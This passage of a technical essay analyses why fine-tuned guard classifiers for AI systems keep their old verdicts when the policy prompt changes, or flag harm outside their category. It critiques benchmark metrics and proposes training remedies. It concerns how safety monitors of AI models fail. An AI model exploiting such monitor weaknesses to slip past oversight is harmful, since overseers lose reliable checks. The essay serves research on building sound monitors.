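| Right both before and after, out of all 100 | 0% | 45% |

Guard M never responds to the deletion, but it scores better on the third line because it had already missed 70 of the violations.

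Li and colleagues' other results help to show which denominator they used. The F1 scores they report for the probe with the full policy match those on their modified version of DynaBench, a test set of conversations with long custom policies, so the probe presumably used the same items. F1 can be written as 2c / (2c + e), where c is the share of all items that are violations the model caught and e is the share it got wrong. Since e is 1 minus the accuracy,

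c = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 0.2688 and an accuracy of 0.6305, which means the violations it caught made up about 6.8% of all items (c ≈ 0.068). The same calculation gives about 23% for DynaGuard-4B (c ≈ 0.230). At least 23% of the items must therefore be violations, and Qwen3-4B caught at most 30% of the violations.

So Qwen3-4B can't have changed its verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" on 64% of all violations, because it didn't flag that many with the full policy. If the rate counted every "safe" verdict, it should be about 70% or more, not 64%, since Qwen3-4B already called at least 70% of the violations safe with the full policy. The rate most likely covers only the violations that each model flagged at first, although the paper doesn't state this.

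On that reading, the violations Qwen3-4B missed don't raise its score, but the models are still compared on different items. Qwen3-4B was tested only on the relatively few violations it flagged, perhaps the most obvious ones, while DynaGuard-8B was tested on a much larger set.

The same paper shows more directly how a test can reward missed violations. To make the modified DynaBench, Li and colleagues shuffled the rules in half of the examples and deleted the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe examples, which made "safe" the correct label for those examples. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original test to 59.5% on the modified one, while Qwen3-4B's rose from 56.9% to 63.1%. Good policy reading can't easily explain that rise, since the modified test was supposed to be harder. Qwen3-4B calls most things safe, and the modified test has more items whose correct label is "safe".

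### Deleting everything and changing the order

Deleting the whole policy is a weaker test. All three models then called nearly everything safe, but a guard could pass this test by learning only that an empty policy means "safe", even if it ignores the rules in a full one.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the order of the rules. They ran four models on GuardSet-X, a separate set of policy examples, and measured accuracy and whether individual verdicts stayed the same across orderings.

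| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Consistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

Reordering the rules, like paraphrasing them, leaves every correct label unchanged. A guard that ignored its policy would therefore pass this test with perfectly consistent verdicts. The inconsistency shows that the order of the rules affects the verdict when it shouldn't. That fault is different from sticking, and Li and colleagues conflate the two when they conclude that both probes "diagnose the same failure".

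They also cite the high standard deviations of the consistency scores, between 31 and 48 points, as evidence that verdicts change arbitrarily. Those values add no information beyond the means, because the mean determines the standard deviation if a verdict is either consistent or not. For example, a consistency of 79.6% always gives a standard deviation of about 40 points.

DynaGuard-8B lost the most accuracy but had the second most consistent verdicts. Qwen3-4B was less consistent. If reordering the rules changes about a fifth of its verdicts, some of its changes to "safe" after a deletion may not be responses to the missing rule. One control would be to delete a rule that the content doesn't break. If the verdict changes almost as often as when the violated rule is deleted, the model is reacting to the edit and not to its meaning. Li and colleagues didn't report such a control.

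### Scoring both sides of a change

The last line of the table for guards M and N avoids the denominator problem by counting a success only if the guard flags the content while the rule is in force and passes it once the rule is gone. *PolicyShiftGuard* (July 2026) applies this kind of scoring to images in a benchmark called PolicyShiftBench, and trains guard models that are also called PolicyShiftGuard.

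The benchmark has 2,000 test items made from 265 images. Each image appears with 7.55 different policy prompts on average, and 262 of the images should be blocked under some prompts and passed under others. Each prompt combines seven policies, one for each category of risk, such as nudity, violence or privacy. For example, a privacy policy for social media allows recognisable faces and licence plates, while one for street-view maps blocks both. Another, for a bank's identity checks, allows only images that show an identity document or a bank card.

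The benchmark keeps its labels consistent by separating what an image shows from what a policy allows. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a licence plate, and the majority answer was used. Fixed logical rules then computed the label under each policy, so when a label changes between two prompts, the cause is a difference in the policies rather than inconsistent annotation. The answers about the images can still be wrong. People who took the test agreed with the labels on 88% of items in one half and 90% in the other.

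The paired score is calculated from groups of items that share an image and a risk category. Within each group, every two items with opposite labels form a pair, and a pair counts as correct only if the guard classifies both items correctly. The group's score is the share of correct pairs, and the final score is the average over all groups.

Suppose an image should be blocked under three prompts and passed under two, which makes six pairs. A guard that always blocks gets three of the five items right but none of the pairs. A guard that gets two of the three blocks and one of the two passes right also has three correct items, but it has 2 × 1 = 2 correct pairs, a score of 33%. Within a group, the score always equals the share of correct blocks multiplied by the share of correct passes:

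group score = (correct blocks / all blocks) × (correct passes / all passes)

A guard that guessed at random on every item would therefore get both sides of a pair right 25% of the time on average. Of the 19 existing systems in the comparison, 15 scored lower than that, apparently because their answers to the same image changed too little between prompts.

| System | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
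| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

F1 can even rank two systems in the wrong order. On the half of the benchmark whose policies PolicyShiftGuard hadn't been trained on, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 56.1 and PolicyShiftGuard-3B had 47.8, but their paired scores were 2.7 and 50.5 respectively. On the other half, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 of 65.9, almost exactly what a guard would get by blocking everything if half the items should be blocked.

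A low paired score shows that a guard doesn't follow its policy, but it isn't enough to show sticking. The evaluator also has to test the original model to learn whether training is responsible. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B scored 4.0, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model from the family it was built on, scored only 4.8, so there was hardly any ability for training to destroy.

### Changing the image as well as the policy

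SafeEditBench, the benchmark in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, varies both the content and the policy. It contains about 60 pairs of images. Each pair consists of a harmful image and a copy in which an image editor removed only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled every image under five policies, ranging from one that permits everything to one under which 59% of the images are unsafe.

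The strictest and the most permissive policies deliberately go against common sense. One forbids pictures of a couple embracing, and another allows images of self-harm. A guard that relies on general ideas about harm can do well under the two middle policies, which reflect ordinary social norms, but not under the extreme ones. In the edited pairs, the policy stays the same while a small part of the image changes, so a guard that responds to the overall scene will give both versions the same verdict.

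*PolicyShiftGuard* reports SafeEditBench results for nine models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no guard training, had a macro-F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) of 48.7. All six existing guards in the comparison scored lower, from 27.5 for ShieldGemma 2 to 45.6 for SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7. This is what we would expect if training on a fixed policy made models worse at following others, but most of the guards differ from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in more than their training. Macro-F1 also doesn't compare a model's verdicts on the same image under different policies, although the benchmark's five labels per image would allow it.

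### Adding rules

Deleting a rule can only turn a violation into permitted content, so a guard that calls everything safe passes the deletion test, just as a model that always answers "no" passes the French question when no user is French. The dynamic-rule test in *SingGuard*, from a team at Ant Group, also adds rules. It has 2,000 examples, divided equally among four cases:

| Change to the policy | Correct verdict before | Correct verdict after | Verdict of a guard that sticks |
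|---|---|---|---|
| The violated rule goes, and a new rule covers the content | Unsafe | Unsafe | Right |
| Only irrelevant rules are added | Safe | Safe | Right |
| The violated rule goes | Unsafe | Safe | Wrong |
| A new rule covers the content | Safe | Unsafe | Wrong |

All four cases also include rules that don't apply to the content, to catch guards that react to any new rule. A guard that keeps its old verdicts scores 50%, as does one that always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe".

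In *SingGuard*'s dynamic-policy evaluation, the general model Qwen3-VL-8B had an average accuracy of 0.6465. SingGuard averaged 0.7415 in its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one in writing before it answers. SingGuard did better, but an average over the four cases doesn't show how accurate either model was when the correct verdict changed. If the cases count equally, SingGuard could have got everything right in the two cases where the verdict stays the same and only 48% right in the two where it changes. It could also have got every change right and done badly on the others. For the general model, accuracy on the changes could be anywhere from 29% to 100%.

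The size of the gain is uncertain for two other reasons. Written reasoning helped Qwen3-4B in Li and colleagues' deletion test without any extra training, so some of SingGuard's improvement may come from reasoning rather than from what it learned about policies. The evaluation also counted any output without a readable verdict as wrong, which could penalise a general model for its formatting.

### An order for the tests

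The tests are best run in an order that lets each result help to interpret the next. For a classifier trained on one prompt, a reasonable order is:

1. Test the original model on the new criterion, using transcripts with both correct answers. If it does little better than chance, choose another criterion, because the later tests couldn't distinguish sticking from a lack of ability.
2. Paraphrase the training prompt, change the answer words and, if the policy has several rules, reorder them. These tests are cheap because they need no new labels. A failure means that the classifier depends on details that shouldn't matter, and changes in its answers during the later tests may then be noise. A pass is no evidence against sticking.
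3. Ask an unrelated question about transcripts that closely resemble the training data, with equal numbers in all four combinations of old and new labels. Compare the fine-tuned model with the original, and record the log-odds as well as the decisions.
4. Repeat this with several other questions, since a classifier can stick on one and follow another. Some of them should be close to the old criterion, such as whether the user is asking about computers at all.
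5. Make the kind of edit that an operator would make, by deleting a violated rule in some cases and adding a rule that forbids permitted content in others. Score each transcript on both sides of the change, and include edits to irrelevant rules as a control.

A classifier that passes the third test, where the new prompt is "Is the user French?", can still fail the fifth, where one rule is deleted from a policy of twenty. The French question looks nothing like the training prompt, but the edited policy looks almost the same. If training has tied the old behaviour to the prompt's general appearance, the classifier may find the small edit harder to follow.

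## What training makes the prompt count?

After training their classifier on labelled transcripts, Martin and Roger tried to correct overflow and sticking by training it again on ordinary requests and answers. This instruction training largely corrected both problems, and the classifier lost only a little performance on the task it had been trained for.

Instruction training has to come after the classification training or alongside it. Qwen3 could already follow instructions before the classification training, and it answered the French question correctly, but this didn't stop it from later taking its task from the training data instead of the prompt.

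The classifier also kept its general ability to follow instructions. Martin and Roger tested Qwen3-8B before and after training on 42,000 cyber-harm examples. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, went from 0.854 to 0.856. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, went from 0.595 to 0.596. Sticking therefore seems to be confined to transcripts that look like the training data, and an operator can't tell from a good IFEval score whether a classifier has the problem.

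### Why the model wrote its own training answers

The requests came from Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public collection in which various GPT models had written the answers. Martin and Roger replaced those answers with new ones written by the Qwen3 model they were training. Training on the original answers would also have taught Qwen3 to write like a GPT model, and they couldn't have told whether a change in its classification came from the new style or from the instructions. The new answers also made the experiment somewhat more like reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own output.

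Regenerating the answers has another effect, which follows from the loss. Suppose the original model answers some request in one way 70% of the time and in another way 30% of the time, and classification training has shifted this to 90% and 10% (invented numbers). On answers written by the original model, the average loss is then −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.76. If the model went back to 70% and 30%, the loss would be 0.61, the lowest possible value. In general,

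average loss = entropy of the original answers + KL(original ‖ trained)

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. The entropy doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so training on regenerated answers pulls the model back towards its original behaviour on those requests. The repair may work by undoing changes that classification training made outside its own task.

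This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't fit all the evidence. The IFEval score suggests that the classifier's behaviour on ordinary requests had hardly changed, so there would have been little to reverse. But IFEval only counts passes and failures, so the underlying probabilities may have changed without affecting the score. If the inference is right, a developer who uses somebody else's answers may not get the same repair.

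### How instruction data drown out classification data

The obvious way to combine the two kinds of training is to shuffle all the examples together. But the training loss is usually an average over every answer token in a batch, and an instruction answer in Martin and Roger's data had 4,000 tokens on average, while a classification answer has one. In a batch of 64 with a single classification example, the number of answer tokens is

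63 × 4,000 + 1 = 252,001

The classification example therefore makes up about 1/252,000 of the average. In a batch of only classification examples, it would make up 1/64, so shuffling makes its influence about 3,900 times smaller.

Shuffling would also put about one classification example in each batch. Martin and Roger used 3,000 classification examples, taken from their logs of coding agents, and 200,000 instruction examples, or 0.95 classification examples per batch of 64. Across the whole dataset, there were 3,000 classification tokens to about 800 million instruction tokens. Shuffling weakened the effect of the classification training at all three model sizes they tried (8, 32 and 235 billion parameters).

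Their main remedy was to do all the classification training before the instruction training. No batch then contains both kinds of example, so the instruction examples don't dilute the classification loss while the model is learning to classify. The model could have forgotten the task during the much longer second stage, but it mostly didn't, and its final performance was comparable to that from classification training alone.

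The other remedy keeps the examples mixed and multiplies the loss on each classification example by 125. In the batch above, the classification example's share rises to 125 / 252,125, or about one part in 2,000. This small share was enough to help, probably because the instruction answers affect the weights less than their number suggests. The model wrote those answers itself, so their gradients largely cancel out, while the gradients from the classification examples keep pointing in similar directions.

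Martin and Roger compared the two remedies on the 8B model. They note that the gains from classifying first persisted much better in the 235B model, but they couldn't afford repeated training runs at that size. A developer with a small model will therefore probably lose more of those gains.

These comparisons all measured classification performance. For overflow and sticking, Martin and Roger report only the version with instruction training second, so it isn't clear whether mixed training with a weight of 125 would also fix them. They also don't show how the effect varies with the amount of instruction training, so two thousand examples might be enough, or it might take two hundred thousand. A developer can find out by saving the model at intervals during the second stage and running three tests on each copy: the trained task, an adjacent category and a changed question. The learning rate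 also needs tuning, because performance was very sensitive to it and the best value differed between data mixes.

### One transcript, several labels

Instruction training has no examples that pair a familiar transcript with a new question and its right answer. A developer can add such examples to the classification data.

Training on more tasks isn't enough to make a classifier use its prompt. Martin and Roger also trained classifiers on a mixture of cyber conversations and agent logs, each with its own prompt. But a two-message chat looks so different from a log full of tool calls that a model can identify the task from the transcript alone. The prompt becomes necessary only when similar transcripts appear under different prompts with different labels.

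The loss shows how much this matters. A classifier that ignores its prompt must give a transcript the same probability q of "yes" every time. If the correct label is 1 in a share r of that transcript's appearances, its average loss is

loss = −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q = r. If the label never changes, that minimum is 0, so ignoring the prompt doesn't increase the loss. The minimum is 0.20 if the label changes in one appearance out of 20, and 0.69 if it changes in half of them. Training can't reduce the loss below this minimum until the classifier starts using the prompt. Developers of guard models have introduced such label changes in several ways.

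In 2023, Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to follow the categories listed in the prompt. For some unsafe examples, they removed the violated categories from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". In other examples, they removed categories that the content didn't violate. Without that second step, a short list of categories would itself have been a clue that the answer was "safe".

Removing categories from a policy can only change labels from "unsafe" to "safe". A model could fit such data by detecting content that is harmful in the usual sense and checking whether the matching category is listed. It would never have to learn that a policy can forbid something most people consider harmless.

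*SingGuard* describes training data in which labels change in both directions. The developers edited existing rules by widening or narrowing their scope, adding exemptions, or changing their priority or the evidence or intent they require. They then relabeled the data under the edited rules. For instance, a request for help breaking into a company's network might become acceptable under a rule that exempts testing with the owner's permission. The developers also wrote new rules outside the model's standard list of risks, such as restrictions on what can be said in legal or sports settings.

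The same content also appeared with the full list of rules, part of the list, a single relevant rule or a single irrelevant one. The developers reworded and merged rules and changed their titles and numbering so that the model couldn't rely on how the policy looked. They say that guards often learn a shortcut from surface patterns to fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict, which is close to the account of sticking given here.

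A weakness of this approach is that language models do the labelling. One model proposed each new rule together with its intended verdict, and others checked that the rule was general and applied to the content. Zhang and colleagues found that general models often fail to change their answers when the criterion changes. If the labelling models have the same fault, their agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, although discarding inconsistent examples should remove some of the errors.

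Li and colleagues took a different precaution when they trained their guard, LPG. They wanted each training example to have its own list of rules, so for each of about 40,000 records they drew between four and ten rules, shuffled them and, in 30% of cases, mixed in one or two rules from another dataset. If the content was unsafe, the list always included the rule it violated.

An unsafe example in this data stays unsafe however much the list varies, so the variation alone doesn't make the verdict depend on the list. A guard could often get "safe" or "unsafe" right from the conversation alone. But LPG must also give the number of the violated rule, which changes with every shuffle, so it has to read the list for that part of its answer. The datasets that LPG draws on also include custom policies, so a general sense of harm wouldn't be enough for every example. Still, the described training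 contains no case in which the same content changes from "unsafe" to "safe", the change that Li and colleagues use in their deletion test.

AdaGuard, from September 2026, judges records of AI agents' actions. Feng and colleagues built its 10,939 training examples with three kinds of change:

- In *policy counterfactuals*, the record stays the same, but a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy changes.
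- In *behavioural counterfactuals*, the policy stays the same, but a fact in the record changes, such as whether the agent refused a request or carried it out.
- In *structural changes*, the rules get a new order, new identifiers or additional rules that the agent didn't violate. The verdict keeps its meaning.

Training on only the first kind could teach a model that any edit to the policy should change the verdict. The structural changes are meant to prevent this. The behavioural counterfactuals should help against overflow because they pair permitted and forbidden actions in records that are otherwise almost identical, so a model can't separate them by topic.

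AdaGuard writes an explanation before its verdict, which creates a milder version of the dilution problem. Feng and colleagues gave each verdict token four times the weight of an explanation token. If an explanation has 200 tokens and a verdict has 10 (invented numbers), this raises the verdict's share of the total weight from 4.8% to 16.7%. In a later reinforcement learning stage, they fixed the verdict's share at two thirds, regardless of explanation length.

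### How much of the improvement comes from the data?

AdaGuard was trained from Qwen3Guard, which was already a guard but had a fixed list of risks. When Feng and colleagues put custom policies into Qwen3Guard's prompt, its 4B version caught 27% of the violations in their test set, while AdaGuard-4B caught 83%. On DynaBench, where the policies come from a different source, Qwen3Guard caught 2% and AdaGuard caught 73%.

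Most of that improvement came from supervised training. On the team's own test, AdaGuard-4B's accuracy was 89.9% after the supervised stage and 89.3% after reinforcement learning. The 8B version's accuracy rose slightly, from 88.4% to 89.5%. The team evaluated the two stages with slightly different procedures, but the differences between stages are too small to explain the improvement over Qwen3Guard's 59%.

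These results don't separate the effect of the counterfactuals from that of the rest of the data. A model trained on the same number of examples without any paired changes might also have learned to judge by the supplied rules. Feng and colleagues write that controlled ablations, which remove one component at a time, are still needed to establish what causes the gains.

In their ablations of LPG, Li and colleagues removed parts of the loss and varied the number of hidden reasoning steps, but they didn't train a version that saw the same lists repeatedly. The closest they came to testing the effect of their data was a version trained on the same corpus that gives its verdict directly, with no reasoning steps. It reached 68.1% on the modified DynaBench, compared with 72.2% for the full LPG and 59.5% for DynaGuard-4B. The varied lists may explain some of the gap of almost nine points between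 the two direct classifiers, but the gap may also come from other differences between their training sets.

The gain reported in *SingGuard* also comes from a combination of new data, written reasoning and reinforcement learning. The developers found that after supervised training, the guard's first word, "safe" or "unsafe", could have too much influence, and the reasoning after it might merely justify it. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the final answer and left the first word out of the update. This lets the guard reach the right answer after a wrong first word, but it doesn't directly train the first word to follow the policy, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single-token classifier.

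The puzzle experiment by Lin and colleagues is still the cleanest evidence that varying the instructions in training causes a model to use them. Varying the names of the moves was enough to make the models follow unfamiliar names.

### Negatives from adjacent categories

Adding varied prompts to the training data addresses sticking, while overflow calls for adding harmful transcripts that the unchanged prompt excludes. For a cyber-harm classifier, the direct remedy is to add harmful chemical conversations, paired with the same cyber prompt and labeled 0. The rule "flag anything harmful" would then no longer fit the training data.

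Martin and Roger didn't try this. It should work for the categories that are included, but the toy classifier from the account of shortcuts suggests that it may not extend to others. That classifier had one weight for harm, one for being about cyber and a constant, and it gave harmful chemistry a log-odds of 7.5. Now add k adjacent categories to the training data, give each its own weight and set the target for harmful examples in them at −5. With the same preference for small weights as before, the log-odds for a harmful transcript from a category that is still missing are

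log-odds = (15 − 5k) / (k + 2)

| Adjacent categories in training | Log-odds for harm of an unseen kind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.8 |

These numbers are invented, but the reason for the pattern is general. When chemistry is the only negative category, the easiest solution is partly to learn an exception, "harmful, unless it's about chemistry", and the classifier goes on flagging burglary plans. Each additional negative category makes it easier to learn to flag only cyber harm. Ten thousand more chemistry conversations would change nothing in this model. So a developer should spread the negatives over many categories, and keep at least one category out of training to test whether the boundary has really moved.

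Negative examples can cause problems if the criterion may change later. Under the cyber prompt, every purely chemical conversation gets a 0, harmful or not, so the model may learn that chemistry always means "no". If that lesson sticks, the model will answer "no" when an operator asks it to detect chemical harm. The earlier training would then hurt performance on the new task, although classification training on related subjects normally helps.

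Using each transcript under both prompts avoids this:

| Transcript | Label under the cyber prompt | Label under the chemical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cyber | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful chemical | 0 | 1 |
| Benign cyber | 0 | 0 |
| Benign chemical | 0 | 0 |

The harmful rows rule out any classifier that ignores the prompt, including one that flags all harm, because each transcript there has both labels, depending on the prompt. Without the benign rows, a classifier could get everything right by checking whether the transcript's subject matches the prompt's. Martin and Roger already had 50,000 conversations on each subject in the same format, so filling this table would mostly mean relabelling them, except for the conversations that involve both kinds of harm.

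*SingGuard* used a similar method, pairing content with a single irrelevant rule. A request for a nerve agent paired only with a rule about hacking is a negative example from an adjacent category. If the same request also appears with the rule that covers it, the two examples teach the model to use the prompt.

Training on two prompts is probably not enough, since a model could memorise what to do for each and still fail on a third. Lin and colleagues drew new words for every puzzle, so memorising them was useless.

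### Penalties for drifting from the original model

If fine-tuning damages an ability that the original model had, another remedy is to limit how far the model can move. Lin and colleagues tried two penalties of this kind on their puzzles:

loss = task loss + α · KL(trained ‖ original)

loss = task loss + α · Σ (weight − original weight)²

The first penalises changes in the model's output probabilities, and the second penalises changes in its weights. The table shows success rates in Sokoban without a penalty and with each penalty at its greatest strength, α = 0.5. As before, a high score in the fake condition means the model kept using the trained names for the moves.

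| Model | Penalty | Trained names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | Output | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Qwen | Weights | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Llama | None | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama | Output | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Llama | Weights | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0 |

Training with varied names did better than either penalty on all the new names, with success rates between 0.84 and 0.92. On the trained names, it gave 0.91 for both models, which is below the unpenalised models but above the models with the penalty on the weights. Those runs lasted 15 passes through the data and the penalty runs only five, but the unpenalised models had learned the trained puzzle well by then, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the gap. (The results for the two weaker output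 penalties are identical for Qwen and Llama, which is probably a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

With a weak penalty on the weights (α = 0.05), Qwen still solved 99% of the puzzles with the trained names, and its score in the fake condition fell to 0.01. But it solved only 17% with letters and 12% with symbols. The penalty had removed the old habit without making the model good at following the new instructions.

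In the card game, the penalties reduced success under the trained rule more. The mildest penalty on the weights lowered Llama's success under that rule from 71% to 56%. It raised success from 0% to 17% when face cards were worth 5, and from 0% to 25% when they were worth 7. Varying the card values had raised those two figures to 64% and 72%, and had also improved performance under the trained rule.

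The output penalty may have failed with Qwen because Lin and colleagues measured the change in output only on the training examples, which all had the same instructions. The penalty therefore discouraged the model from learning the task, but it didn't depend on what the model would do under different instructions. Training on regenerated answers also pulls the model towards its original outputs, but on requests outside the classification task. That difference could explain why training on regenerated answers worked so much better, though the two experiments used different tasks and neither tested this explanation.

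### Choosing by situation

If the criterion is fixed, nobody will change the prompt, so sticking doesn't matter, but overflow still does. The developer should first collect harmful examples from several adjacent categories and label them 0 under the prompt that the classifier will use once deployed. These labels take little work, apart from checking for transcripts that fall into two categories. If the classifier still flags a category that was left out of training, instruction training is the remedy with direct evidence.

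If operators will edit the criterion, the training data should contain the same transcripts under many criteria, with labels that change in both directions. Some edits should leave the label unchanged so the model doesn't learn to react to every edit. All versions of a transcript should stay together in either the training set or the test set, as in Feng and colleagues' dataset, and some criteria should appear only in the test set. The relabelled transcripts cover the kind of edit operators are most likely to make, and instruction training can follow to cover questions the developer didn't think of.

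With little labelled data, a prompted model that hasn't been fine-tuned is a better starting point, and it should reason before answering if the delay is acceptable. When reasoning is too slow, Martin and Roger's method can train the model without human labels. They had the model reason in writing before labelling each transcript, trained it to give those labels as single tokens, and repeated both steps with the improved model. After five rounds, its performance came close to that of a model trained on the true labels.

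They did this with one criterion at a time, which leaves the prompt as uninformative as before. A developer could have the model label each transcript under several criteria and train on all of the results. This would produce counterfactual labels and take some computing time. The labels would include the model's own mistakes, particularly where it fails to follow a definition of harm that differs from the one it usually applies. The few human labels available are therefore most useful on transcripts whose label depends on the criterion, and the developer should save them for testing.
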